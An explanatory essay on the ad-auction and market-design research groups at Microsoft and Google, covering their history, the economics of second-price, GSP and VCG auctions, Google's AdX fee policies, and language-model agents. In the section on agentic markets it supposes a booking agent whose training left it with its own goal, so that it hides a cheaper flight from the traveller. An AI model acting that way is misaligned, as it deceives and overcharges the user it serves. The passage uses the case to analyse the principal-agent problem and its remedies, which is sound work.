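# Economics and computation research at Microsoft and Google, from ad auctions to language-model agents

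## What the two groups are and the economics they use

Microsoft Research and Google Research each employ a group of economists and computer scientists who study how to run auctions, how to match buyers with sellers, and what people do when a market's rules give them a reason to lie. Microsoft's group is called Economics and Computation, and Google's is called Market Algorithms. Both developed around search advertising, which the two companies sell by auction. In the 2020s both turned to language models, the programs behind chatbots, and to what happens when these programs write, buy, sell and negotiate for people.

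Researchers in these groups publish in academic journals and conferences, much as professors do, but they work for companies that sell products. Revenue is an obvious possible influence on which problems they study, and it comes mostly from advertising at Google and from software and cloud computing at Microsoft. Rules about what employees may publish, the researchers' own taste, and current interests in their discipline could also matter. These influences are hard to separate. For example, an auction theorist who joins a company that sells ads by auction will probably write about ad auctions, but might well have done so at a university.

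### The groups and their neighbours

According to *Economics and Computation*, Microsoft Research's group aims to design and build markets and platforms with "robust and socially desirable properties". The argument for combining the two disciplines is that each covers a gap in the other. Economists have a theory of how self-interested people respond to rules, and statistical methods for testing it. Computer scientists know what a computer can calculate in a reasonable time, and how closely it can approximate an answer when the exact one is out of reach. A search engine needs both, because an ad auction is useless to it if the result takes too long to compute or depends on false information from bidders.

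Microsoft's Economics and Computation group belongs to the New England lab in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and also has members in the New York lab. When Microsoft Research advertised internships for summer 2026, it listed Redmond as a third location and said the two eastern labs together had about fifty full-time researchers and postdocs across all fields. The group is a small part of that total. In September 2026, the staff list in Microsoft Research's *Economics and Computation* had sixteen names: nine researchers and economists, a postdoc, two program managers and four research assistants who had not yet started a doctorate. The group's own record of its assistants shows that one of the four had finished in 2025 and gone to Cornell. Among the nine, Nicole Immorlica and Brendan Lucier are theorists of market design, David Rothschild works on forecasting and public opinion, and Markus Mobius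 runs experiments on how people learn from one another.

All nine and one of the program managers co-authored a May 2025 paper, *The Agentic Economy* (Rothschild, Mobius and colleagues, 2025). The paper, which is close to a group manifesto, describes how they expect AI programs acting for consumers and businesses to affect markets.

Google ties its group to products more openly than Microsoft does. According to Google Research's *Market algorithms*, the group's mission is to "analyze, design, and deliver economically and computationally efficient marketplaces across Google", and its research is meant to improve Ads and other products that work as markets. Seven of the eight research areas on the page concern advertising, and the eighth is machine learning from people who may have a reason to give the algorithm false data. Market Algorithms is part of a larger team, which Google Research's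 *Algorithms & optimization* describes as several overlapping groups with customers across the company, including Search, YouTube and Cloud.

It is harder to establish who works there now, because Google's page for the group lists no members and its newest dated papers are from 2019. Individual profiles are more current. Google Research's *Renato Paes Leme*, the profile of a research scientist in New York, lists publications on topics from ad auctions to auctions in which language models take part. In February, Google (2026) advertised for a Market Algorithms scientist, with duties ranging from writing research papers to working with Ads, Waymo (the self-driving car company) and other product teams to turn theory into products.

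Mission statements are weak evidence that Google's group works for the ad business and Microsoft's for science, because companies write them partly to recruit. *Microeconomics*, from Microsoft Research, describes a wider circle of company economists that includes several members of the group, and lists every product group at Microsoft among their internal partners. Preston McAfee, a former chief economist, recalls in it that economists priced Windows and the cloud service Azure, worked on market design for the search engine Bing and helped the legal department. The two companies have also drawn on some of the same people. Michael Schwarz, Microsoft's chief economist, once held that post at Google Cloud. Vahab Mirrokni, the Google vice president whose team covers market algorithms, worked at Microsoft Research before joining Google in 2008. Two careers don't prove much, but they make it less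 likely that the groups differ because their members learned different economics.

Several other teams at the two companies, including those of the chief economists, employ economists or study agents, and outsiders easily confuse them with the research groups. Schwarz's office at Microsoft works closer to the business. Microsoft's internship notice *Research Intern* (2024) lists topics including cloud marketplaces, search auctions, pricing contracts and how much computing capacity to build. But the office also overlaps with research. Its interns are supposed to finish the summer with a draft economics paper, and Sonia Jaffe, one of the nine researchers in Economics and Computation, is also listed among its economists. Google's chief economist, Fabien Curto Millet, reports to Ruth Porat, the president and chief investment officer of the parent company Alphabet. According to the World Economic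 Forum's *Fabien Curto Millet* profile, his team advises on business decisions, follows the wider economy and deals with regulators and policymakers.

Ad engineering teams run the systems that the theorists write about. One such team, gTrade, bids in real time for Google's advertisers on several ad exchanges, the marketplaces where websites sell their ad space. In a 2026 job notice, *Data Scientist, Research, gTrade*, Google valued the ad space that passes through the team's software at about $20 billion a year.

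Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, is another separate group. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over its daily operations in August 2026 and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to Nolan's *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026). DeepMind has its own researchers on systems of many agents, whose *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) discusses linked digital markets where AI agents trade with one another. In January it also advertised for an economist to study the economy after artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do roughly whatever people can, according to Business Today's *Google DeepMind to study how economies function after AGI* (2026). The work of DeepMind and Google Research also overlaps. Kavukcuoglu oversees the development of Gemini, Google's language model, but Mirrokni, at Google Research, co-leads the work on Gemini's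 data and several of its agent projects, according to his Google Research profile, *Vahab S. Mirrokni*.

### Mechanism design and the second-price auction

Both groups use mechanism design, the theory of how to choose the rules of an auction or other procedure so that self-interested participants produce a desired outcome. This is difficult because the designer lacks information that the participants have. For example, a seller who wants an item to go to the bidder who values it most has to ask the bidders how much they value it, and they may gain by answering untruthfully.

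Suppose a seller has one item, worth 10 to Ana and 7 to Ben. If the winner pays their own bid, Ana won't bid 10, because winning at that price gains her nothing. She would like to bid just over 7, but she doesn't know how much Ben values the item, so she has to guess. If she bids 6 and Ben bids 6.50, the item goes to Ben, who values it less.

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Ana now does best by bidding exactly what the item is worth to her. The two-step proof uses *v* for her value, *b* for her bid and *p* for the highest bid anyone else makes.

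1. Ana's bid does not set her price. If *b* is above *p* she wins, pays *p* and gains *v* − *p*. If *b* is below *p* she loses and gains nothing. All her bid decides is whether she wins.
2. She wants to win when *v* is above *p*, and to lose when *v* is below it. Bidding *b* = *v* gives her exactly that, whatever *p* turns out to be. Bidding more changes the result only when *p* lies between *v* and *b*, and then she overpays: with a bid of 12 against a rival's 11, she pays 11 for something worth 10. Bidding less changes the result only when *p* lies between *b* and *v*, and then she misses a bargain: with a bid of 6 against Ben's 7, she gives up a gain of 3.

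The argument holds whatever Ana knows about her rivals, and whether or not they bid sensibly. A mechanism like this one, in which reporting your real value is always a best strategy, is called a truthful mechanism. Truthful mechanisms are useful in practice because bidders don't need to spy on each other, and the auctioneer can treat each bid as the bidder's real value.

The outcome is also good by the usual measure, welfare, which is the total value participants get. Ana gets the item, so welfare is 10. The price only determines how that value is divided, with 7 going to the seller and 3 to Ana. Consumer welfare, which is the value buyers get minus what they pay, is 3. Total welfare is defined the same way when there are many items and bidders. In one of the papers that Google Research features, it is the sum, over all participants, of the value each puts on the bundle of items it receives.

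Raising revenue can sometimes lower welfare, which matters for a research group inside a company that sells things. If the seller refuses any bid under 9, Ana pays 9 instead of 7, and welfare is still 10. But the seller picked 9 without knowing her value. If her value had been 8, the item would have gone unsold and welfare would have dropped from 8 to zero (assuming the seller has no use for the item). So a seller who sets the minimum price for revenue will sometimes reduce welfare. Google's group lists choosing such minimum prices as one of its topics under ad exchanges. The "desired outcome" in the definition of mechanism design is whatever goal the designer chooses, and the mathematics works equally well for any of them.

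The VCG auction generalizes the second-price auction to many items. Each winner pays the value that the other bidders lose because it takes part. With a single item, this is the second-price rule. Ana pays 7 because, without her, Ben would have won an item worth 7 to him. Search engines came to sell ads through a related auction, the generalized second-price auction (GSP), in which each advertiser pays, per click, the bid ranked just below its own. Unlike the second-price and VCG auctions, GSP is not truthful.

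Under conditions that are normal in advertising, even the plain second-price auction no longer guarantees that bidding one's true value is the best strategy. Most online ads go through long series of auctions, and a bidder who reveals a high value today may lead the seller to charge more tomorrow. An advertiser with a budget of 10 and two auctions ahead may also do better to bid low in the first and save the money for the second. Google's group wrote that economists understand how to combine efficiency with good incentives when bidders have no budgets, but otherwise only in very simple cases. Much of the group's published work deals with the more complex cases that involve budgets.

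### Acting through an agent

The proof also assumes that Ana bids for herself. Suppose she sends a broker, who can inspect the item when she can't and who earns a fee of 1 for every win. The item is worth 10 to her, and a rival bids 11. The broker tells her it is worth 12, bids 12, wins, pays 11 and collects the fee. Ana loses 2, including the fee, and she can't tell that the broker misled her unless she can judge the item herself. The auction is still truthful, but its guarantee applies to whoever places the bid, which here is the broker rather than Ana.

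This is the principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you to serve your interests when you cannot fully observe what they do. Ana could pay the broker a share of her gain, *v* − *p*, instead of a fee per win, or she could pay someone to check the broker's work. Either way, she needs some measure of what she got. Advertisers who let Google's gTrade software bid for them are in Ana's position. The software may bid well, but they need a way to find out.

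Language models put many more people in that position. A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model to take actions, such as searching, negotiating or paying, for a person or firm. Rothschild and colleagues argue that the early gains from such models were mostly within existing tasks, and that the larger economic effect will come from making it easier for consumers and businesses to communicate. They distinguish assistant agents, which act for consumers, from service agents, which act for businesses. A market where such agents search, negotiate or transact is an agentic market. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), a survey chapter for economists, treats the institutions these markets would need as an open question.

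Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what the people it serves intend. This definition is ambiguous because an agent usually serves at least two parties, the user who gives it instructions and the company that made it.

A traveller might ask an assistant agent for the cheapest direct flight to Lisbon, and the agent might book one for $240 when another airline had a seat for $200.

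Nobody arranged for the traveller to overpay, but it may have made a mistake. Perhaps it misread a page or stopped looking after the first acceptable offer.

The maker's incentives may also differ from the user's. For example, the company behind the agent might earn a commission from the more expensive airline and build the agent to favour it. The software then works as its maker intended. This is the principal-agent problem, with the maker in the role of the broker.

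Training may instead have given the agent a goal of its own. Developers train agents partly by rewarding some behaviours over others. If they rewarded completed bookings, the agent may have learned to pursue bookings for their own sake, and to hide the cheaper flight because travellers who see more options sometimes leave without buying. Neither the traveller nor the maker asked for that. AI safety researchers usually mean this kind of case by "misalignment".

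The traveller loses the same $40 in each case, but the remedies differ. Testing and a more capable model should reduce mistakes, but they won't remove the incentive a commission creates, and a more capable agent might steer its user more skilfully. The natural remedies for a maker's incentives are disclosure, competition from other agents, or payment tied to what the user saves. A goal that came out of training calls for different training and closer monitoring of the model's behaviour. It isn't clear that a fine or a bonus would influence the program itself, although a company that loses customers over the program's behaviour has a reason to retrain it.

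It is difficult to tell the cases apart from outside. One could change the commission and see whether the recommendations change. Lopsided recommendations alone don't show that an airline paid for them, because an agent that always takes the first offer will favour whichever airline answers fastest.

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind researchers likewise separate mistakes from misalignment, and add misuse by people and what they call structural risks. They expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, to handle most mistakes, and they focus their strategy on misuse and misalignment. They class most harms that arise when many AI systems serve many people as structural risks, and think each of these problems will often need its own remedy. They have no separate category for an AI maker whose interests differ from its users'. Economists have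 had a theory of that problem for decades. A company's own researchers may find it the most awkward failure to study, since the maker could be their employer.

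## 2005–2014: How search advertising brought economists into industry labs

In the mid-1990s, websites sold advertising much as magazines did. A salesperson negotiated a fee for showing an ad a fixed number of times, and the smallest contracts were typically a few thousand dollars a month. In 1997 GoTo, which later became Overture and then part of Yahoo, began auctioning keywords instead. Advertisers bid for a word such as "Hawaii", the highest bidder got the top place among the paid links, and each advertiser paid its own bid each time someone clicked its link.

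The auction was popular, but the bids never settled down. Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz (2006) explain why with an example in *Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction*. Two ad slots get 200 and 100 clicks an hour, and three advertisers value a click at $10, $4 and $2. The $4 advertiser bids $2.01, just enough to outbid the $2 advertiser. The $10 advertiser then needs only $2.02 for the top slot, so the $4 advertiser goes to $2.03, and the bids climb by pennies. At about $3, the $4 advertiser is better off dropping back to $2.01 and taking the second slot, and the climb starts again. Advertisers therefore had a reason to pay for robots that could update their bids quickly. If only the $10 advertiser had a fast robot, the search engine might collect about $2 a click, no matter how much the top two advertisers valued their clicks.

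Google avoided this problem when it launched its own pay-per-click auction in February 2002. No advertiser in a given slot wants to pay more than a cent above the bid below, so Google's system charged that amount automatically. Overture later switched to this design, known as the generalized second-price (GSP) auction.

Google's revenue in 2005 was $6.14 billion, and over 98% of it came from GSP auctions. A rule change that raised auction revenue by 1% was worth about $60 million a year, enough to employ many economists.

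The companies needed game theorists in particular because bids change when the rules do. Engineers can estimate what a new payment rule would earn by replaying last month's bids through it, but the estimate will be wrong if advertisers would have bid differently. Susan Athey, an economist who advised Microsoft, says in WiDS's *Bringing an Economist’s Perspective to Data Science with Susan Athey* (2020) that engineers see a database of bids as static, while economists see firms with objectives. Preston McAfee, then Yahoo's chief economist, similarly told Swift (2010), in *Economists round out tech giants' workforces*, that engineers are nice people who assume everyone else is nice too, and that spammers take advantage of what they build.

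### Why GSP is not truthful

With a single slot, a generalized second-price (GSP) auction is the same as an ordinary second-price auction, and advertisers do best by bidding their true value. With several slots, an advertiser can sometimes do better by bidding less, because one who loses the top slot still gets the next one, perhaps for much less money.

Edelman and colleagues show this by changing their example so that the second slot gets 199 clicks instead of 100. If everyone bids truthfully, the $10 advertiser takes the top slot, pays $4 a click and earns (10 − 4) × 200 = $1,200. If it bids $3 instead, it drops to the second slot, where it gets one fewer click but pays only $2 for each, and earns (10 − 2) × 199 = $1,592.

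A VCG auction removes the incentive to underbid by charging each advertiser the value that the others lose because of its presence. Without the $10 advertiser, the $4 advertiser would get one more click, worth $4, and the $2 advertiser would get the second slot's 199 clicks, worth $398. The $10 advertiser therefore pays $402 for the top slot, or $2.01 a click, and earns 2,000 − 402 = $1,598. If it underbid and dropped to the second slot, it would earn $1,592, which is $6 less. That $6 is also the welfare lost when the two ads swap places, since one click goes to a firm that values it at $4 instead of $10.

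| Auction and bids | Top slot pays | Second slot pays | Search engine collects | The $10 advertiser earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSP, truthful bids of $10, $4 and $2 | $800 | $398 | $1,198 | $1,200 |
| GSP, the $10 advertiser bids $3 | $600 | $398 | $998 | $1,592 |
| GSP, settled bids of $10, $2.01 and $2 | $402 | $398 | $800 | $1,598 |
| VCG, truthful bids | $402 | $398 | $800 | $1,598 |

The third row shows where the bids might come to rest. Varian (2005), in *Position Auctions*, worked on this problem independently of Edelman and colleagues and reached much the same answer. Write *x* for the clicks a slot gets, *p* for its price per click and *v* for an advertiser's value per click. Varian looks for prices at which no advertiser would rather have someone else's slot at the price that person pays. For the advertiser in slot *s* and any other slot *t*, this means

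(*v*ₛ − *p*ₛ)*x*ₛ ≥ (*v*ₛ − *p*ₜ)*x*ₜ.

Checking the slots directly above and below is enough. Edelman and colleagues call bids that pass this test "locally envy-free". Many sets of bids pass, and in the set that costs advertisers the least, everyone pays what they would pay under VCG. In the example, that means the $4 advertiser bids $2.01. It earns $398 in the second slot and would earn the same in the top one, so it has no reason to try to move up.

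At the other extreme, the search engine earns $1,602 under Varian's formulas, twice as much, but only if the losing advertiser bids $4 for clicks worth $2 to it.

Both papers give reasons to expect the cheaper outcome. Varian thinks a sensible advertiser will bid as high as it can without risking being worse off if it moves up a slot. Edelman and colleagues imagine advertisers dropping out as a clock shows a rising price. The $2 advertiser leaves at $2. The $4 advertiser leaves at $2.01, because at that price the top slot is no better for it than the second slot at $2. They prove that this game has only one equilibrium in which strategies vary smoothly with values, and that every advertiser does as well in it as under VCG. So GSP gives advertisers a reason to misreport their values, but once they have all learned how, the ads should end up in the right order at VCG prices.

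Evidence on whether real bidders behave this way is mixed. Varian found that the model described prices in Google's own auction reasonably accurately. *Equilibrium bids in sponsored search auctions* found many possible equilibria. It also found that advertisers valued a click less when it came from further down the page, whereas both original models assume that a click is worth the same in any position. The study estimated that a different rule could have raised revenue from the search term "Broadband" by at least 49%.

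The case against the old first-price auction now looks weaker. Ostrovsky and Skrzypacz (2024), in *Pure-Strategy Equilibrium in the Generalized First-Price Auction*, show that bids in this auction can settle down if the search engine ranks ads by bid times a quality score with a random element. Revenue can then be substantially higher than under GSP. Quality scores are realistic because Google multiplied bids by a measure of how likely people were to click on the ad. Under GSP with these scores, an ad with a bid of $2 and a score of 3 would beat one with a bid of $5 and a score of 1, and would pay about $1.67 a click, the lowest price that keeps it ahead.

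### Why the companies kept it

Varian and Harris (2014), in *The VCG Auction in Theory and Practice*, recall that GSP's main architect, the engineer Eric Veach, worked out a truthful version a few months after the launch and showed it to Varian, who recognized it as VCG. Google seriously considered switching in the summer of 2002 but shelved the idea. The existing auction was growing fast and took up the engineers' time, VCG was harder to explain to advertisers, and advertisers would have had to bid more than they were used to.

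Switching from GSP to VCG could reduce revenue until advertisers adjusted their bids. In the earlier example, where the second slot gets 100 clicks, GSP bids can settle at $10, $3 and $2, which brings the search engine $800 an hour. If the search engine switched to VCG and nobody changed their bids, it would collect $700. Revenue would return to $800 only when the $4 advertiser raised its bid from $3 to $4. That could take a while with many advertisers, some of whom rarely look at their bids. Edelman and colleagues add that revenue after the switch would be uncertain, because even simple auctions that are equivalent in theory produce different results in experiments.

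Ten years later, Google adopted a version of VCG for the ads it matches to the text of pages on other websites. By then it wanted to vary the layout, for instance by showing one large, relevant ad in place of four small ones, and GSP made it hard to work out what to charge. These ads also competed in ad exchanges that ran second-price auctions, where bids shaded for GSP put them at a disadvantage. VCG gave Google a way to price the varied layouts, and it encouraged advertisers to bid truthfully, so their bids no longer needed adjusting for the exchanges. The new system went live in late 2012, and Varian and Harris wrote that it seemed to be working well.

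### The chief economists

Google introduced its ad auction before it had an economist. Varian, then at Berkeley, joined as a consultant in May 2002, according to ECB's *Hal R. Varian*, three months after GSP went live. He told Swift that Eric Schmidt, the chief executive, had suggested he look at the ad auction, and that fellow economists asked him whether this was economics. He moved to Google full-time in 2007. By the end of 2010 his staff included ten economists, statisticians and other analysts.

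Microsoft's chief executive, Steve Ballmer, personally recruited Athey from Harvard to help build a search engine and an ad platform to fund it. She worked as a consultant with the title of chief economist for about six years. Biographies differ on when she started, with Worth giving 2007 and Stanford HAI listing the role as 2008 to 2013. The search engine, Bing, never caught up with Google, but Athey thinks the investment gave Microsoft expertise in machine learning and cloud computing that proved more valuable.

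McAfee left the California Institute of Technology for Yahoo in 2007. He told Price (2018), in *R. Preston McAfee*, that technology companies' acceptance of economists was then "still fairly fragile". By 2010 his team had seven economists with doctorates and five specialists in game theory and algorithms. Their work went beyond auctions. David Reiley, one of the economists, matched more than a million Yahoo users to a national retailer's customer records and found that online display ads raised the retailer's revenue by about 5% among shoppers who saw them. McAfee moved to Google in 2012 as a director of strategic technologies rather than chief economist, and became Microsoft's chief economist in 2014.

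Michael Schwarz, who has that post now, also started in the industry at Yahoo. He was one of the three economists who wrote the GSP paper. Its August 2005 draft lists him at Berkeley, and a draft from a year later lists him at Yahoo Research.

The companies hired Schwarz and Athey for an interest they already had. Schwarz was studying search auctions before he worked for a company that ran them, and Athey was building models of them at Harvard when Microsoft contacted her. Varian, by contrast, took up the subject because Google pointed him to it. But even researchers who chose the topic themselves needed the companies' help to study it. In November 2005, Edelman and colleagues thanked Yahoo and David Pennock, a computer scientist there, for data and advice. Varian thanked a Google executive, Jonathan Rosenberg, for permission to publish.

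### New England, and a workshop at Google

Chief economists mostly answer questions from executives. The research labs had more freedom, although the people who set them up also talked about business.

Microsoft announced its New England lab in February 2008 and opened it that July in Cambridge, Massachusetts, under Jennifer Chayes and Christian Borgs. The couple had run Microsoft's theory group in Redmond and had no training in economics; both came to computer science from mathematical physics. The lab was meant to combine algorithms with the social sciences, and the announcement listed online advertising engines and "fraud-resistant monetization" among the applications (Microsoft, 2008). In an interview with Knies, in *Microsoft Research New England's Focus*, Chayes described algorithmic game theory as a way to work out what to do when many self-interested parties interact. One of her two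 examples was advertisers who pay Microsoft to match their ads with keywords. Borgs said that companies can't design an online product first and find a business strategy for it later.

In the same interview, Chayes said that Microsoft didn't look to research for short-term profit, and Borgs said that one shouldn't tell researchers what to do. The company chose which fields to hire in, partly because of advertising, but let the people it hired choose their own problems. Chayes expected that on some days up to two-thirds of the researchers would be visitors, postdocs and interns, who would take Microsoft's problems back to their universities.

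The New England lab's first two permanent hires were Adam Kalai, who worked on game theory and machine learning, and Yael Tauman Kalai, a cryptographer. Knies reports in *New England Lab Celebrates 5 Years of Interdisciplinary Success* that by the lab's fifth anniversary, Markus Mobius had arrived from Harvard to run a program in which academic economists studied Microsoft's data, and the lab had recently hired Nicole Immorlica and Brendan Lucier. Mobius, Immorlica and Lucier are still in the Economics and Computation group.

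Google's corresponding group was already at work by January 7, 2009, when it held a one-day workshop with university researchers. *Market Algorithms and Optimization Meeting* (Mirrokni and Muthukrishnan, 2009) summarizes the Google talks, whose topics included how to sell ad space in advance, what to do when the company can't honour a reservation, how advertisers should bid across many keywords, and what happens over time when all advertisers adjust their bids at once. The organizers wrote that truthfulness was impossible in repeated auctions with budgets and might not be the right goal.

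All of these were practical problems for Google's ad business. Mirrokni and Muthukrishnan thought it remarkable that some were also among the hardest open problems in the field. The guest list supports this, since professors with no ad business, such as Éva Tardos of Cornell, Silvio Micali of MIT and Immorlica, then at Northwestern, also came to talk about equilibria, collusion and budgets.

### Yahoo's cuts and the New York lab

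Yahoo had some of the best researchers in this field, but the company was in decline. In the spring of 2012, under a new chief executive, it laid off staff. The head of Yahoo Research had already left. The New York researchers kept their jobs, but they took the layoffs as a warning and looked for work elsewhere. Microsoft moved quickly and hired a large share of them.

Microsoft opened its New York lab on May 3, 2012 with fifteen researchers. The theory blog Computational Complexity counted thirteen hires from Yahoo. According to Chayes, who ran the new lab along with the one in New England, five of the fifteen worked on economics: Pennock, Sébastien Lahaie, Justin Rao, Giro Cavallo and David Rothschild, who was later the lead author of *The Agentic Economy*.

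Three of the founders told Knies why they joined, in *Microsoft Research Debuts N.Y.C. Lab*. Pennock said the deciding factor was the chance to work for Chayes, and that the New England lab already mixed economists and computer scientists the way he liked. Duncan Watts, a sociologist, cited Microsoft's respect for both basic and applied science, the rare chance to found a lab, especially in New York, and the prospect of using Microsoft's data. John Langford, who works on machine learning, praised the company's speed, its support for basic research, the prospect of collaborations that would lead to products, and a new openness that let him continue working on his open-source software.

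Microsoft published these answers on opening day, so the founders were not going to mention salary or the state of Yahoo, but the answers do show that they presented work on products as an attraction. Pennock planned to visit Redmond immediately to meet the product groups, and expected to work a lot with the Online Services Division. Lahaie was working with that division within a year. Although advertising had brought the economists in, they also worked on other things. Rothschild went to another part of the company and ran election polls on the Xbox games console, which drew millions of responses. His forecast for the 2012 presidential election, made with Pennock and another colleague, was right in every state except Florida.

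### The closure in Silicon Valley

Microsoft made its own cuts two years later. On September 18, 2014, researchers at its Silicon Valley lab learned that the lab would close the next day, according to Computing Research Association's *The Closing of MSR Silicon Valley and MSR’s Letter* (2014). The closure was part of a plan by Satya Nadella, the new chief executive, to cut 18,000 jobs. The lab worked mainly on distributed computing, but fifteen of its fifty researchers were theorists, according to Computational Complexity's *Goodbye MSR-SVC* (2014), which also describes a 2008 visit to talk there about connecting computer science with economics.

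Twenty-eight computer scientists signed an open letter of protest, and many more added their names later. In the passage quoted in Computational Complexity's *MSR SVC Letters* (2014), they complained mainly about the timing. Universities hire once a year, so anyone who lost a job in September 2014 would wait until September 2015 for an academic post, and the signers thought Microsoft should have kept people on until then. Shum replied for Microsoft in *Microsoft Open Letter to Academic Research Community* that every part of the company had to share in the cuts, and that it still had more than 1,000 people in research. Welsh (2014) thought the protest was overdone. By his count, about 75 researchers had lost their jobs, and he didn't expect this to hold Microsoft back much. He suggested that the theorists should learn from how few companies pay for long-term research.

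Both companies cut research that outsiders admired, so academic quality did not protect a lab. It is unclear whether usefulness to the business helped. Microsoft's New York and New England labs, where it kept its economists, survived the 2014 cuts, which fits the idea that work close to advertising is safer. But Shum gave no reason for closing the Silicon Valley lab rather than another, and most of Yahoo's New York group left even though Yahoo's economists worked on the company's main source of income.

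The economists were more secure than the labs. Three companies ran large ad auctions and few people understood how the auctions worked, so McAfee and Schwarz could each work for all three in turn, and Pennock's colleagues could move almost as a group. Theorists whose specialty only one or two companies would pay for had fewer places to go. Researchers therefore had a reason to stay close to advertising even when no manager asked them to.

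## 2014–2022: Research on the ad auctions Google and Microsoft were running

In January 2023 the US Justice Department and a group of states sued Google over display ads, the banners and boxes beside articles on other companies' websites. The trial made many internal Google documents public. One of them, from 2014, describes a change to the fees on Google's ad exchange. Google researchers later published a paper on the same idea, so anyone can now compare the company's plan with the published research.

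Google is a middleman in display advertising. It runs AdWords, which advertisers use to buy ads, and AdX, the exchange where the auction takes place. It also runs DoubleClick for Publishers (DFP), the software that publishers (websites with ad space to sell) use to choose which ad to show. In 2014 Google took about 14% of an advertiser's money at AdWords and a further 20% at AdX.

### How a fixed fee blocks a sale

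Suppose a publisher won't accept less than $1.70 for an ad space, and the best bid on AdX is $2. Both sides could gain from a sale, but a 20% fee would leave the publisher only $1.60, so AdX has to reject the bid.

In *Dynamic Sell-side Revshare on AdX*, a design document for Google engineers, Pal and Lin (2014) proposed lowering the fee in such cases. AdX would charge the advertiser $2, pay the publisher $1.70 and keep 30 cents, a fee of 15%. They expected revenue to rise by about $128 million over an unspecified period and the average AdX fee to fall to 19%.

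To keep the average from slipping further, AdX would flip a weighted coin before each auction and apply the old fixed fee in some share of them. The software would update that share for each publisher's site:

new share = 1 − (1 − old share) × observed fee ÷ target fee.

If AdX was using the fixed fee in 40% of auctions and its fee had averaged 12% against a target of 19%, the share of auctions using the fixed fee would rise to just over 60%. Under this plan, the fee could fall below 20% but never go above it.

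The plan also changed the auction for advertisers. With a fixed fee and a publisher minimum of $1.70, an advertiser has to bid at least $2.125 to win, and a winner with no close rival pays $2.125 whether it bid $3 or $5. With the flexible fee, a bid between $1.70 and $2.125 can also win, but the advertiser pays its full bid. An advertiser who bid $2 could have bought the same space for 25 cents less by bidding $1.75. In that range AdX was no longer a second-price auction, and bidding one's real value was no longer the best strategy. Pal and Lin realised that buyers might notice the change if, for example, they won with a bid of $1.10 against a $1 minimum, when the old fee would have required $1.25. They planned experiments on what minimum price to show buyers.

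### Recovering the fee in other auctions

In *Dynamic Revenue Sharing*, a paper from the 2017 NIPS machine-learning conference, Balseiro, Lin and colleagues extend the idea to an exchange that has promised to keep at most 20% over a whole series of auctions, instead of in each one. An exchange that takes 15% in one auction can then take more than 20% in another.

We can add a second ad space to the example, with a publisher minimum of $1 and top bids of $3 and $2.50. It sells for $2.50 under any of these rules. We also assume that the publisher can get its $1.70 minimum for the original space from another buyer if AdX doesn't sell it.

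| Fee rule | $1.70 space: advertiser pays / publisher gets | $1 space: advertiser pays / publisher gets | AdX keeps | Publisher gets in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 20% | not sold on AdX / $1.70 elsewhere | $2.50 / $2.00 | $0.50 | $3.70 |
| Fee can fall below 20% | $2.00 / $1.70 | $2.50 / $2.00 | $0.80 | $3.70 |
| Fee averages 20% | $2.00 / $1.70 | $2.50 / $1.90 | $0.90 | $3.60 |

When the fee only has to average 20%, AdX earns the most by taking 15% on one space and 24% on the other. The publisher ends up 10 cents worse off than under the fixed fee. It now gets 80% of everything advertisers pay, so the $2 sale adds $1.60 to its revenue, and it could have sold that space elsewhere for $1.70. The publisher also loses on any other sale that the fixed fee had blocked, since the fee only blocks sales in which 80% of the price is less than the publisher's minimum.

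Balseiro and colleagues write that their policies also raise payments to publishers, and in this example AdX's payments rise from $2.00 to $3.60. But that measure leaves out what the publisher gives up by not selling elsewhere, which is how the model defines the minimum price. Real publishers might still gain, because some probably set minimums higher than any other buyer would pay, as a bargaining tactic, and would welcome the extra sale.

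The mathematics concerns how to choose the reserve price, the lowest price at which the exchange will sell. Write *c* for the publisher's minimum, *α* for the exchange's maximum share, and *r*\*(*c*) for the reserve price that would maximize profit if the space cost the exchange *c*. When the cap applies to every auction separately, the best reserve price is

*r* = max{ min{ *c*/(1 − *α*), *r*\*(*c*) }, *r*\*(0) }.

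If the publisher's minimum is very low, the exchange can ignore it and charge *r*\*(0), the price that brings in the most revenue. For intermediate minimums, it charges *c*/(1 − *α*), which is $2.125 in the example, and keeps its full share. For high minimums, too few advertisers would pay *c*/(1 − *α*), so the exchange lowers the price and accepts a smaller share.

When the cap applies only on average, the solution uses a weight *μ* between 0 and 1, which reflects how far the cap, as opposed to the publisher's minimum, limits the exchange's profit. If advertisers pay *x*, the publisher gets (1 − *μ*)*c* + *μ*(1 − *α*)*x*. The exchange sets its reserve price as if the space cost

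(1 − *μ*)*c* / (1 − *μ*(1 − *α*)),

which is never more than *c*. With a 20% cap, a $1.70 minimum and *μ* = 0.5, that comes to about $1.42. So the exchange may sell a space for less than the publisher's minimum, make up the difference itself, and recover the money on easier sales.

This formula keeps both promises to the publisher only in expectation. Balseiro and colleagues therefore designed versions that keep them for certain, and tested them on two days of bids for the ad space of 20 large publishers on "a major ad exchange". They set prices using data from one day and measured the results on the next. With a 20% cap, the changes relative to a fixed fee were:

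| Policy | Exchange profit | Paid to publishers | Ad spaces sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap holds in every auction | +1.29% | +2.33% | +0.86% |
| Cap holds on average, with a refund at the end | +9.37% | +9.37% | +8.30% |
| Average cap and every minimum kept at all times, simple version | −2.17% | +0.69% | −21.87% |
| Average cap and every minimum kept at all times, hybrid version | +3.81% | +5.93% | +5.26% |

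Averaging raises profit much more than lowering the fee alone, but more than half of the extra profit disappears if the exchange has to keep its promises at every moment. The researchers ran simulations on old bids and assumed that advertisers bid their real values and publishers report their real costs. The assumption about advertisers is more reasonable here than under Pal and Lin's rule, because the exchange fixes the reserve price before it sees the current bids, so no winner's bid sets the price that winner pays.

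Max Lin co-wrote both the product's design document and the paper. The design document credits input from colleagues with the usernames "jimgiles" and "mpal", and the paper thanks Jim Giles and Martin Pál. Vahab Mirrokni and Renato Paes Leme of Google Research also co-wrote the paper, but the design document names neither, so it is not evidence that they worked on the product. Google had an engineering plan, with a revenue estimate, three years before the paper appeared. The problem came from Google's business, and the researchers found a more profitable solution with better incentives for advertisers.

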